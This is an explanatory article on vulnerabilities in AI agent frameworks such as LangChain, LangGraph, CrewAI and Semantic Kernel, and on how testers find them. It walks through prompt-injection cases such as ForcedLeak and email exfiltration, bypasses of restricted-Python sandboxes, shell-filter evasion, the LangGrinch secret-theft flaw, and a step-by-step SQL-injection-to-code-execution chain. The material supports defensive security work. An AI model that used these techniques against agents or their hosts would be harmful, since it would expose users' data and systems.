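# Security vulnerabilities in AI agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI, and how penetration testing finds them

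## How an agent framework works and what counts as a vulnerability in it

An agent framework is a software library or server that lets a language model take actions. By itself, a model only takes in text and returns text. LangChain, the company behind one of the best-known frameworks, defines an agent as "a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete". A tool is a function the framework lets the model use, such as a web fetch, a database query or a code interpreter. The model chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task ends. The framework builds the text the model reads, runs the tools it chooses, keeps the conversation in memory and passes work from one agent to another.

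All of that is ordinary program code, much of it in Python, and it can have the same flaws that programmers have been finding in web servers for decades. But much of its input comes from a model, and outsiders can influence the model by writing something that it will read. Researchers, vendors and framework makers therefore disagree about whether to attribute a given failure to the framework, the application that a developer built on it, or the model.

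### The frameworks in use

LangChain is an open-source library for building agents and other applications around language models. LangGraph, from the same company, works at a lower level. Developers use it to define a long-running agent as a graph of steps linked by saved state. On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, its makers name Klarna, Replit and Elastic among the companies that rely on it. pepy.tech's *langchain* page, which tracks PyPI downloads, showed 159.0 million in the 30 days to early November 2026, and its *langgraph* page showed 61.4 million in mid-November.

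These download counts include automated builds, in which a company's servers fetch the package again each time they test or deploy their own software, so they don't measure the number of users. They can also vary widely, as they do for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which Google describes on PyPI's *Agent Development Kit (ADK)* page as a code-first framework that suits its Gemini models best but works with others. pepy.tech's *google-adk* page showed 28.6 million downloads over 30 days soon after a release in May 2026, and 10.0 million in the autumn. The breakdown by version is more useful for judging security. Nearly ten million of LangChain's downloads over the latest quarter were of version 0.1.11, when the current release was 1.4.8, so a flaw can stay in circulation long after the developers have fixed it.

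CrewAI's makers describe it on PyPI as a Python framework, written independently of LangChain, that organises agents into "crews" and offers "flows" for developers who want tighter control over each step. It had 50,675 GitHub stars in May 2026, according to ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. Stars are bookmarks by GitHub users, so they measure attention more than use. Microsoft's AutoGen, also for teams of agents, has about 61,000 stars according to beam's *microsoft/autogen* page, an undated third-party tracker. However, Microsoft has stopped developing AutoGen. According to the *AutoGen* README, the project is in maintenance mode and managed by the community, and new users should start with Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft built this successor from AutoGen and its Semantic Kernel library, and it had 9,265 stars in April 2026, according to ecosyste.ms.

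PyPI Stats' *langflow* page lists Langflow as a Python package with a built-in web application, in which users assemble an agent by connecting blocks on a screen. Unlike the others, it is therefore a server as well as a library, which matters when somebody leaves an instance open to the internet. Ecosyste.ms' *langflow* page showed 54,524 stars and 139,548 monthly downloads in April 2025, so these figures are older than those for the other frameworks.

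### One request, step by step

LangChain's tutorial *Build customer support with handoffs* follows a customer who writes in about a cracked phone screen. The request is a useful example because it passes through every place in a framework where security can fail. Each of these places is a trust boundary, a point where data from a less trusted party enters a more trusted part of a system and should be checked.

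The framework first assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will read, from the developer's instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. At the opening step of the tutorial, the system prompt tells the model to find out whether the phone is under warranty, and the only available tool records the answer. The developer controls the instructions and the tool list, but the customer controls the message, so the first trust boundary is inside the prompt. Frameworks mark this boundary with roles. In the safety guidance for its Agent Framework, Microsoft gives the system role the highest trust, treats user, assistant and tool messages as untrusted, and warns developers never to put untrusted text in a system message.

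That rule is easier to break than it looks. In the tutorial's later steps, the framework copies the recorded warranty status into the system prompt. This is safe because the recording tool is defined to accept only two values, in warranty or out of warranty. If the developer had allowed free text, the model could have recorded the customer's own words, and the framework would then have copied them into the most trusted part of the prompt.

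Next the framework sends the prompt to the model, often over the network to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model replies with either text for the customer or a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its arguments. When the customer confirms the warranty, the model returns a call to the recording tool with the value for "in warranty". Although the provider runs the model, everyone whose text is in the prompt has some influence on the reply, so the second boundary lies where the reply re-enters the application. Microsoft tells developers to treat a tool call's arguments like a stranger's input to a website. They should compare values with a list of permitted ones, limit lengths, confirm that a file path stays inside the intended folder, and never paste an argument straight into a database query.

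The framework then executes the call. The tool is the developer's function, and it runs with the application's permissions. In the tutorial it only writes to the agent's own state, but in a working support desk it would more likely query an order database or issue a refund. This is the first step at which a bad decision can have effects outside the conversation. By default, Microsoft Agent Framework runs every tool without asking the user, and developers have to turn on approval for the tools they consider risky.

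The framework puts the tool's result in a message with the identifier of the matching call, adds the message to the conversation and calls the model again. This step can bring in text that the developer doesn't control, without anyone noticing. A confirmation that the warranty status is on record comes from the developer's code, but a tool that fetches an old support ticket, a web page or an email returns text that a stranger may have written. The model reads that text along with the rest of the conversation. The loop repeats until the model answers without calling a tool or the step limit is reached, which LangChain's standard agent function sets at 9,999 steps unless the developer lowers it.

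A component called the checkpointer saves a snapshot of the agent's state at each step, as LangChain's *Checkpointers* page explains, and files it under a thread so that the customer can return the next day and carry on. The tutorial keeps these snapshots in the program's memory, but a deployed agent normally needs storage that survives a restart. Anyone who can write to that storage controls what the framework later loads. Microsoft treats restoring a session from an untrusted source as accepting untrusted input, and points out that an attacker with access to the store could change the roles on saved messages. For example, the framework could load a customer's message as a system message.

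The last step is the hand-off. The recording tool notes the warranty status and changes the agent's current step, so on the next turn the framework loads a new prompt and a different tool for classifying the fault. In the tutorial, the "second agent" is the first agent with new instructions, but LangChain also uses this mechanism to switch to a separate agent. Either way, what the customer said can influence the next step through the state. The tutorial never checks the customer's warranty claim against a sales record. That is fine in a lesson, but in production anyone could get a free repair by lying about the warranty. *Design principles* for agent systems, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, classifies messages between agents and reads from memory as untrusted, like user input, and adds that "the agent itself is not a trust boundary".

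*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the same loop into eight stages, from perceiving the request to reflecting on the answer. Most attacks in the 274 papers it covers target the stages where the model reasons and selects an action. This count reflects published research, much of it about manipulating models, so it is a poor guide to how often the code around the model fails.

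### Prompt injection and the flaw it reaches

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker addresses the model, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, page or message that the agent reads for someone else. Injected text can do harm only if the model's output can trigger some effect, such as a tool sending data out or a function running code.

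Bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that prompt injection is usually a delivery mechanism and rarely the root cause. He describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. Anyone can send that user a message containing instructions for the assistant. In one version, the assistant adds to its summary an image whose URL contains the private text, and the user's browser sends that text to the attacker when it loads the image. In another, the assistant can send email and mails the summary out. In a third, it can fetch web pages and puts the data in the URL it requests.

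The injected message is nearly the same in each version, but the fixes differ. The developer can stop the application loading images from unknown sites, ask the user before any email is sent, or limit web requests to addresses the user supplied. Closing the second and third reports as duplicates of the first would leave two vulnerabilities unfixed, and Thacker complains that managers of bug bounty programmes do this. Thacker estimates that about 95% of cases fit the pattern. That figure is one bug hunter's impression, and bug hunters lose money when a programme merges their reports.

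ForcedLeak, a chain of flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce platform that researchers at the security vendor Noma disclosed in 2025, has the same structure. According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, an attacker could place instructions in the description field of a public enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent sent customer records to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted domains, but its registration had expired and the researchers had re-registered it for about five dollars. Removing the domain from the list would have blocked that route, but the model would have remained just as likely to follow instructions planted in a form.

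The reply to Thacker is that prompt injection is a weakness in its own right, which every agent inherits and no application developer can repair. A model receives its instructions, the customer's message and the fetched web page as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. Nothing in the model separates them the way an operating system separates its core from the programs it runs. Microsoft says prompt injection works for this reason, since the model cannot distinguish an instruction the developer wrote from one that arrived inside the data. Special training and careful system prompts make injection less likely to succeed but do not eliminate the problem.

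The two sides disagree more about what to call the problem than about how to handle it. If nobody can make the model reliable, developers have to limit what a deceived model can do, as Thacker also advises. O'Reilly's article recommends fixed rules in ordinary code, such as a payment limit, that apply to each proposed action regardless of why the model proposed it. Microsoft (2026) has added a related experimental feature, FIDES, to Agent Framework. It labels content as trusted or untrusted and checks the labels before each tool call, so the framework can block a call that the model chooses to make. The reply is stronger when the task depends purely on judgement, because nobody can write a fixed rule for whether an email is fraudulent.

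### Three places for the fault

A framework flaw is one in which the framework's own code does something unsafe when a developer uses it as intended. LangGraph had one in the component that turns saved state, called a checkpoint, back into program objects. LangGraph used this component by default for all checkpoints. According to the advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, an attacker who could get an application to save data in a particular format might be able to run their own Python code when the application reloaded it. The flaw was fixed in version 3.0 of the langgraph-checkpoint package.

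An application can be insecure even if its framework is sound. LangChain gives the example of a user who asks an agent with database access to delete a table. The framework correctly passes the request along. The mistake was giving the agent an account that can delete tables, and the fix is a read-only account limited to the tables the agent needs, which a framework update can't provide. LangChain advises developers to assume that a model will use its credentials in any way their permissions allow. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, collects deliberately unsafe code and settings in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and other frameworks in its *Insecure Agent Samples*.

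Sometimes the code and permissions are both correct, but the model follows a malicious instruction. Thacker's example is an agent that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker gets a sentence into the logs that causes the model to ignore a real intrusion, so no alert goes out. A person could review every log entry, but then the agent would have no purpose. Thacker accepts that the injection itself is the vulnerability in this case, and that developers can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

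LangChain makes much the same division when it decides which reports to accept. Its disclosure programme excludes prompt injection unless the injection is used to exploit a flaw in the framework's code. It also excludes faults in a developer's own code and problems that appear only under non-default settings. LangChain is therefore setting the limits of its own responsibility, and those limits depend heavily on its defaults. It could be responsible for a dangerous option that is on at installation, but not for one that developers must switch on themselves. Microsoft's decision to run tools without approval would be hard to classify under this rule, since it is a default but also a documented choice that developers can reverse.

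### CVE, CVSS and the KEV catalog

A confirmed flaw in published software usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public reference made up of a year and a number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. An accompanying advisory lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. LangChain publishes its advisories on GitHub, alongside the affected code.

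The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The person scoring a flaw answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much a successful attack harms the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. ForcedLeak scored 9.4, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical. The basic score does not measure how likely an attack is. It also suits libraries poorly, because the same framework flaw may be out of reach in one application and open to every visitor in another, so the scorer has to assume how the framework is used.

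CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. An entry in the catalog is better evidence of danger than a high severity score. A flaw's absence is weaker evidence that it is safe, because victims may not notice or report an attack.

CVE records cover framework flaws far better than other kinds of fault. CVE identifiers are assigned to products that other people can obtain, so if a bank builds an agent for its own use and gives it too many permissions, the mistake doesn't get one. Nor, usually, is one assigned when a model follows a bad instruction. A count of CVEs therefore misses most faults outside the frameworks, however common they are.

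### Penetration tests, red team exercises and vulnerability research

| | Who authorises it | What is in scope | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The system's owner, in writing | Named systems and accounts, for a fixed period | A report of what worked, how serious it is and how to repair it |
| Red team exercise | The owner's senior management, often without warning the defenders | A goal, such as reaching customer records, by any agreed route, including through staff | An account of how far the team got and whether the defenders noticed |
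| Vulnerability research | Nobody, if the researcher tests a private copy of public software; the maker may set rules for reports | A product, in any version that the researcher can obtain | A private report to the maker, then usually a public advisory and a CVE |

A penetration test of the phone company's support agent would cover its prompts, tools and permissions as well as the underlying framework. A researcher who studies LangGraph examines only the framework, but a flaw found there may affect everyone who uses it. "Red team" is the loosest of the terms. AI companies often use it for any attempt to make a model misbehave, while Shahriar and colleagues use it for offensive security work in general.

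Testers also differ in what they know at the start. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish between a black-box attacker, who can only send queries to the model and see its output, a grey-box attacker, who also knows, for example, the system prompt or the tool definitions, and a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights. Open-source frameworks blur these categories because an attacker who knows nothing about a company's application can still read the source code of the framework it is built on.

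Security vendors do a good deal of the vulnerability research. Cyera, which sells data security, began auditing AI frameworks in late 2025, and its *LangDrained* describes three separate paths to sensitive data through LangChain. Cyera says they work against any enterprise LangChain deployment, but this is a sweeping claim and the company has a commercial interest in making it. LangChain takes reports on its open-source code through Intigriti, a platform that sorts submissions for software makers, but pays no reward for them. LangChain's page there shows 190 submissions, 25 acceptances and $13,250 in payouts, so the totals probably include another LangChain programme that does pay.

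## When a framework runs the model's output as code

In an ordinary tool call, the framework passes the model's arguments on as data. The flaws in this section arise when the framework runs some of the model's text as code, by passing it to an interpreter, which executes source code directly, or a shell, which runs typed commands. In Python, this usually happens through the built-in functions `eval`, which computes a single expression, or `exec`, which runs whole statements. Both accept any valid Python of the right form, whoever wrote it. An outsider who can influence the text can therefore run their own code on someone else's machine over a network, which is called remote code execution.

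NVIDIA's AI red team, which assesses AI systems before they go into production, lists running `exec` or `eval` on model output among the most serious problems it repeatedly finds. The damage can extend beyond the machine that runs the code. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a web application that solves maths problems by having a model write a program. With a carefully worded problem, an attacker could get the model to write a program that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

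### From an arithmetic question to Python

LangChain shipped almost exactly that application as a ready-made component called LLMMathChain. In LangChain, a chain is a fixed sequence of steps around a model call. Language models at the time were unreliable at arithmetic but could write short programs, so LLMMathChain left the calculation to Python. It put the user's question, such as a request for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers, into a prompt template that told the model to answer with Python code. It then passed the code to an interpreter and returned the result.

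The design relied on the template to keep the model to mathematics. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how the red team replaced the question with an instruction to repeat Python code the team had written. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model repeated the code, and the chain executed it. Because a user could dictate the model's output, the trust boundary lay between the model and the interpreter, where LangChain had put no check.

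A third party had already publicly reported the flaw on LangChain's GitHub page on January 30, 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain had no immediate mitigation, so NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), covers every version through 0.0.131, and the flaw scored 9.8 for severity. NVIDIA says version 0.0.141 fixed the flaw, while Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, says 0.0.142 did.

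By July 2023 the chain was using numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. Its evaluation function called `eval` without properly sanitising the input, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631*, so arbitrary Python could still run even though numexpr looks much narrower than a full interpreter. Because the `eval` call was now in a third-party package, a developer who read only LangChain's source would have missed it. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched release.

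On July 31, 2023, LangChain also moved everything that had raised a CVE into a separate package, langchain_experimental. LangChain (2023) explained that the library had started as an experiment and that the company now wanted a core that was fit for production. Developers who needed only the core no longer received the risky chains, but those chains still ran model-written code. Socket's *LangChain Experimental* reproduces the new package's warning that parts of it may be dangerous outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what executed code can read, write or contact. The warning adds that a component without a security notice isn't necessarily safe.

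The experimental package included PALChain, named after "program-aided language models". It also turned a word problem into Python, but it inspected the code before running it. The check parsed the program into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts, and could reject calls to four forbidden functions and import statements, which load extra modules.

Researchers at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks got around this with a built-in function that also loads modules. It worked because calling the function is not an import statement, and the function was not one of the four forbidden ones. The researchers told LangChain on September 1, 2023. The company posted a warning on the package's PyPI page the next day, then added to the list of forbidden functions. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) lists 0.0.306 as the fixed version and describes the flaw as a bypass of the fix for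 an earlier flaw, CVE-2023-36258.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) names eight internal Python attributes that the check still allowed, even with the longer list, and that an attacker could use to run code. LangChain blocked those attributes in langchain-experimental 0.0.52. A different component, LLMSymbolicMathChain, later passed untrusted input to a function in the algebra library SymPy that again used `eval` internally. Safety's *langchain-experimental* lists that flaw, CVE-2024-46946, as affecting versions from 0.1.17 until the fix in 0.3.1.

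Other frameworks had similar problems. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) describes a research team that found 13 vulnerabilities across six frameworks, including 12 that allowed remote code execution. The team also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 of them to remote code execution. The application findings matter more here than the framework findings because they show that developers had exposed this kind of component to users.

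### CrewAI's fallback when Docker is missing

CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool was meant to protect the host machine by running the model's Python inside a Docker container. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the file system and that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. Code that deletes every file in the container doesn't affect the host's files.

But if the tool could not reach Docker, it ran the code in SandboxPython, a restricted Python environment, instead of the container. Docker might not be installed or might have stopped, so an attacker would not necessarily have to disable anything. SandboxPython had a list of modules that the code could not import, but the list omitted `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python call compiled C functions directly. Code that imported `ctypes` could escape the restrictions.

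Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found the problem. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) divides it into two CVEs. CVE-2026-2275 covers the escape through C functions, and CVE-2026-2287 covers CrewAI's failure to check that Docker is still running. An attacker can exploit the problem through direct or indirect prompt injection, but only if the developer has enabled code execution on the agent. The same note covers two other flaws, in how other CrewAI tools handle files and web addresses.

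CrewAI disputed part of this, saying that the tool checks for Docker at the start of each execution and that its public documentation describes the fallback. Even if both statements are true, the flaw remains, because the tool still ran the code when Docker was missing. Engineers call this failing open, whereas a system that fails closed refuses to continue when a protection is missing. CrewAI's tool failed open silently, as the company acknowledged.

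The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified CrewAI on January 5, 2026 and published the flaws on March 30, when no complete patch was available. CrewAI at first planned to add `ctypes` to the blocked modules and to consider an option to fail closed. By May 20 it had removed both the interpreter tool and the fallback. It now tells developers to use external sandboxes and says that current releases fix all four flaws, but it doesn't give a version number in its statement.

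### A hotel search that ran Python

Developers using Semantic Kernel, the Microsoft framework that later contributed to Agent Framework, could expose a code interpreter without knowing that their agent would run code. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this with an agent that finds hotels.

The agent kept its hotel records in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which searches records by meaning. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with the city as an argument. Before that search, the framework narrowed down the records with a filter, which it built by pasting the city into a line of Python and passing that line to `eval`. If the city argument contained a quotation mark in the right place, Python interpreted the text after it as code.

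This is the same mistake as SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, but here the attacker reaches the vulnerable line by prompting the model to supply a city name that contains code. Microsoft's researchers needed only one prompt to start a program on the machine that hosted the agent.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and added three protections. The framework accepted only a lambda, a small function written as a single expression. It also rejected code containing any name on a list of dangerous ones, and it removed Python's built-in functions before running the filter. The researchers got past all three with a valid lambda that used names missing from the list and did not need the removed functions.

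The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected Semantic Kernel for Python before version 1.39.4 when the search tool used the in-memory vector store with its default filter. GitHub scored it 10.0 in MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026). CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists 9.9, a score that applies if the attacker already has low-level access to the system.

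### Restricted Python and operating-system isolation

PALChain, CrewAI's fallback and the hotel filter all tried to make Python safe by removing parts of it. This approach keeps failing because code executed through `eval` or `exec` runs in the framework's own process, where it shares memory with the API keys, open database connections and customer records that the framework is using. Only the restrictions on the language keep the code from reaching them.

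Python gives code many ways around such restrictions. Every value has a link to its type, each type has a link to its parent, and from the ancestor that all types share, code can find the other types loaded in the process. Some of those types can load modules or run commands, so code can start from a harmless value and reach a capability whose usual name the developer has removed, as Microsoft's researchers did. Code can also use modules such as `ctypes` to call C functions, which aren't bound by restrictions that exist only in Python. To write a complete blocklist, a developer would have to know every such path, including those that a later Python release or an installed package adds.

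The operating system can instead control code when it tries to open a file or contact another machine. If the model's program runs in a separate process with few permissions, these actions must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the process is allowed to perform them. The check works the same way even if the Python is heavily disguised. The developer's task is also easier, because listing the two folders a program needs is much simpler than listing every way to misuse Python.

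Restrictions inside the process can still work when the task is very narrow. Microsoft repaired the hotel filter mainly by replacing the list of forbidden names with lists that permit only comparisons, basic logic, arithmetic, fixed values and a few safe functions, which are all a filter needs. A general code interpreter can't use this method because users want it to import libraries and read files, and almost any list strict enough to be safe would make it useless.

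Operating-system isolation has weak points too. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let code escape. A virtual machine, which has its own kernel, is harder to escape. A developer can weaken either one by giving it a folder of passwords or unrestricted network access.

In the other major Semantic Kernel flaw, the framework gave the model a way around its sandbox. The .NET version has a plugin that runs the model's Python in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, away from the machine that hosts the agent. Helper functions on the host copy files into and out of the sandbox. According to Microsoft, a developer had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool the model could call, and the helper did not check where on the host it saved a file. An injected prompt could therefore make the agent write a script in the sandbox and copy it to a host folder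 whose contents Windows runs when the user next signs in.

Semantic Kernel's download helper could copy an attacker's file from the sandbox to the host, so the attacker did not have to break the sandbox. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* notes that the attacker could write to any location the Semantic Kernel process could reach, including the application's own program files. The upload helper, in both the Python and .NET versions, could copy private host files into the sandbox. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), is dated February 6, 2026. Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package fixes the flaw by removing the model's access to the download helper and checking file paths when a developer's own code calls it.

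### Filters in front of a shell

Agents that write software often need a shell to install packages and run tests. Many use a filter to search each proposed command for dangerous patterns before it reaches the shell. *GuardFall*, a 2026 survey by the AI security vendor Adversa AI, found that 10 of 11 open-source agents could be made to run harmful commands. Only five of those ten had a filter that failed. The others had no filter or relied on a container that users could turn off.

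The filters fail because they check the original text of a command, but Bash, the shell that these agents use, rewrites the command before running it. Bash strips quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs nested commands to insert their output. A filter may therefore miss a forbidden program name that appears only after this rewriting. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes the same mismatch. Adding more patterns to the filter doesn't help much, since an attacker can usually write the command another way.

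A better filter parses the command as Bash would before checking it, and requires human approval whenever the outcome depends on something the filter can't determine. It still needs to account for what each program does with each option. Many ordinary file utilities can delete or overwrite data with certain options, and Adversa AI found that such commands got past even the stronger filters. Restricted Python has the same problem, because a filter has to predict what a command will do, whereas the operating system only has to allow or block the action.

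### When the tool is supposed to run code

An attacker's ability to run code is enough to make a hotel search vulnerable, but a code interpreter is meant to run code. The official classifications reflect this difference. GitHub classified the hotel filter flaw as code injection, an entry in CWE, a standard list of types of software weakness. The CERT Coordination Center instead filed CrewAI's escape under exposed dangerous functions, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) records.

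A workable test for whether running the code is a vulnerability must consider who could have supplied it and what it can reach. Such a test can be based on NVIDIA's recommendation that when a model's output triggers a call to another service, the call should have the lowest privileges held by anyone who contributed to the prompt. Applied to code, this means that running it is a vulnerability if the least trusted contributor isn't entitled to everything it can read, change or contact, even when the tool works as designed.

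| Situation | Who can shape the code | What the code can reach | Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer has an agent run a script on the developer's own laptop, and the agent reads nothing from outside | The developer | The developer's own files and accounts | No |
| The same agent first reads a project written by a stranger | The developer and the stranger | The developer's own files and accounts | Yes |
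| A public website answers sums with the original LLMMathChain | Any visitor | Whatever the server process can reach | Yes |
| An interpreter runs in an empty, disposable container with no network access | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Temporary files in the container | No |
| The same interpreter falls back to restricted Python on the host | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Potentially, whatever the host process can reach | Yes |

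The software and the permissions are identical in the first two rows. The agent becomes vulnerable when it opens the stranger's files, possibly months after its security review. This is why people who try a framework on their own machines may see nothing wrong with a component that would be disastrous on a public server.

The last row is CrewAI's case. The tool could switch to a weaker environment during operation without telling anyone, so the developer had not necessarily chosen it. In CrewAI's defence, developers had to enable code execution themselves, the documentation described the fallback, and the company said that anyone who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. Library makers often have to rely on documentation because they can't see how customers use their code, but a warning to the developer does not limit what a stranger's code can reach. If CrewAI had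 stopped with an error and required an explicit setting to continue without Docker, developers who chose that setting would have faced the same danger, but much more of the blame would have been theirs.

The test is hard to satisfy for agents that read widely. An agent that browses the web reads text from people who have no rights on the user's machine, so under a strict reading of the test, the code it writes should have no privileges there. A disposable container comes close to that and works well for a task like charting public data. It works less well for an agent that publishes a company's software, because publishing requires the company's credentials. The developer can split the work so that the part of the agent that reads strangers' text never holds the credentials, or can accept the risk.

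A container that starts empty can also end up holding sensitive data when a user uploads a file. Suppose a user gives the agent a payroll spreadsheet and asks it to compare the salaries with figures on a public web page. An instruction hidden in that page can influence the code the model writes, and that code can read the spreadsheet. The host is safe, but if the container has network access, the code can send the salaries to whoever wrote the page.

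## When saved memory and state become executable

An agent with no code interpreter can still run an attacker's code if its framework rebuilds saved objects unsafely. To save an agent's state, a framework converts it to text or bytes, a process called serialization. Deserialization is the reverse: rebuilding program objects from stored or transmitted data.

Suppose the phone company's support agent keeps a repair ticket with a customer's name and the date the repair is due. JSON, a common text format for data, can express text, numbers, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values), but it has no notation for dates. If the framework saves the date as plain text, the reloaded program can't calculate how many days late the repair is. So the framework instead saves the name of Python's date class, the module that contains it (`datetime`), and the arguments 2026, 3 and 12. When it loads the ticket,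 the framework imports that module, finds the class and calls it with the three numbers.

The description is in effect an instruction to the program. If the framework will import any module and call anything in it, whoever writes the saved data can make the program call functions in Python's standard library that delete files or run shell commands. Python's built-in format, pickle, allows this by design, and its documentation warns against loading pickled data from untrusted sources. LangGraph leaves pickle off by default, but LangChain, the company, reproduced much of the danger in its own formats.

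### LangGrinch and the missing escape

The package underneath LangChain applications, langchain-core, marks its serialized objects with a reserved dictionary key, "lc". `dumps()` and `dumpd()` write the data, and `load()` and `loads()` read it back. When the reading functions find a dictionary with that key in the expected form, they treat it as a serialized LangChain object and rebuild it.

A dictionary that comes from a user can also contain "lc". The writing functions should have escaped such a dictionary by wrapping it so that the reading functions would leave it alone, but they had no code to do so. Yarden Porat, who also found the hole in CrewAI's Docker fallback, reported the flaw (CVE-2025-68664) on December 4, 2025 and named it LangGrinch. In an account for Cyata (2025), Porat suggests that it survived for two and a half years because auditors looking for unsafe deserialization study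 the code that loads data, while the mistake here was a missing step in the code that saves it.

An attacker can deliver the dictionary through prompt injection, without sending the application a file. In LangChain, a model's reply has text and fields for structured extras, `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, and the injection can get the model to put a dictionary of the attacker's choosing into those fields. When the application then does something routine, such as streaming its progress to a web page, LangChain serializes the reply and reads it back. The reading function finds "lc" and builds what the dictionary describes. The developer may never have called `load()`, and had little reason to distrust data that LangChain itself had just written.

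LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), lists 12 affected uses, including message history, some caches and the older version of the event-streaming function. In Nexus Podcast's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal, who co-founded Cyata, which the security vendor Check Point bought in 2026, points out that a prompt injection filter has little to detect because the attacker only asks for a tool call with certain parameters.

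LangChain let the reading functions create objects only from an approved list of classes, which covered its own packages and, according to Cyata, its connectors to providers such as OpenAI and Amazon. Most of these objects are harmless to create. The trouble came mainly from how LangChain handled secrets. Programs often receive passwords and API keys as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to them at start-up. To keep a key out of saved files, LangChain wrote only the variable's name and looked up the value on loading. This lookup was on by default, so an attacker could plant an entry naming the variable that held the company's OpenAI key, and LangChain would replace the entry with the key.

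The attacker still had to get the key out. If the rebuilt data went back into the conversation, the model might repeat the key. Porat also found a route for an attacker who never sees the agent's answers. The approved list included the class for chat models on Amazon's Bedrock service, which sends a web request when a program creates an instance of it. The attacker could choose the address and have LangChain put the value of any environment variable into one of the request's headers.

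Whether LangGrinch also allowed remote code execution is less clear. One approved class holds prompt templates, which can be written in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python. Porat found that this required the application to fill in the template later, and had not found a way to run code through `loads()` alone. But in the August 2026 podcast, Tal described LangChain's deserialization flaw as remote code execution that threatened any agent that saved and reloaded its memory. The written evidence supports a narrower claim. The advisory describes the theft of secrets and the creation of approved classes, in 12 named situations, and its severity score of 9.3 reflects a high loss of confidentiality but only a low loss of integrity.

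GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions, one for each of two release lines. Both add the missing escape. LangChain also turned off the automatic lookup of secrets, shortened the default list of approved classes and blocked Jinja2 templates unless a developer allows them, knowing that these changes would break some applications. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) records the same flaw in handling "lc" in the company's JavaScript package.

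### A forged row in LangGraph's query results

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) shows how an attacker could combine two flaws in LangGraph to run any command on the server. One flaw was in how LangGraph searched its saved checkpoints, and the other was in how it rebuilt them.

LangGraph's checkpointer can store its snapshots in SQLite, a database that lives in a single file. Each row contains a snapshot as bytes, a label for the format of those bytes, and metadata such as a user's name and a step number. An application can show someone the earlier stages of a conversation by calling `get_state_history()`, usually with a filter. The filter has a key and a value, such as "user_id" and "alice" for Alice's checkpoints. LangGraph turns the filter into a query in SQL, the language that such databases use.

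LangGraph sent the value to the database separately from the query, so the database could not run it as SQL. But it put the key directly into the query between quotation marks, so an attacker could add SQL by including a quotation mark in the key. A quotation mark in a city name similarly let an attacker add Python to Semantic Kernel's hotel filter. Developers often write the keys themselves and take only the values from users, which may explain why LangGraph protected only the values.

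By itself, this flaw (CVE-2025-67644) exposed other people's data. LangChain's advisory, *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (OSV, 2025), describes a key that makes the filter's condition true for every row, so the query returns every checkpoint in the database.

The flaw in rebuilding objects, CVE-2026-28277, was in LangGraph's decoder for msgpack, a compact binary format. Like JSON, msgpack has no notation for most Python objects, so LangGraph added one that represented a simple object by a module name, the name of something in that module, and an argument. The decoder imported the module, looked up the name and called it with the argument, as in the example of the repair date. It had no list of permitted names, so it would call anything.

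An attacker could combine the two flaws in a single request:

1. The attacker asks the application for checkpoint history and supplies a crafted filter key.
2. The key closes the quotation and adds a second query, using an SQL operator that appends one query's results to another's. This second query doesn't look anything up. It spells out the contents of one row, including the label for msgpack and some bytes that the attacker has prepared.
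3. The database returns the forged row in the same form as a real one.
4. LangGraph reads the label and passes the bytes to its msgpack decoder.
5. The bytes name a function that runs shell commands, with the attacker's command as the argument. The decoder calls the function, and the command runs on the server.

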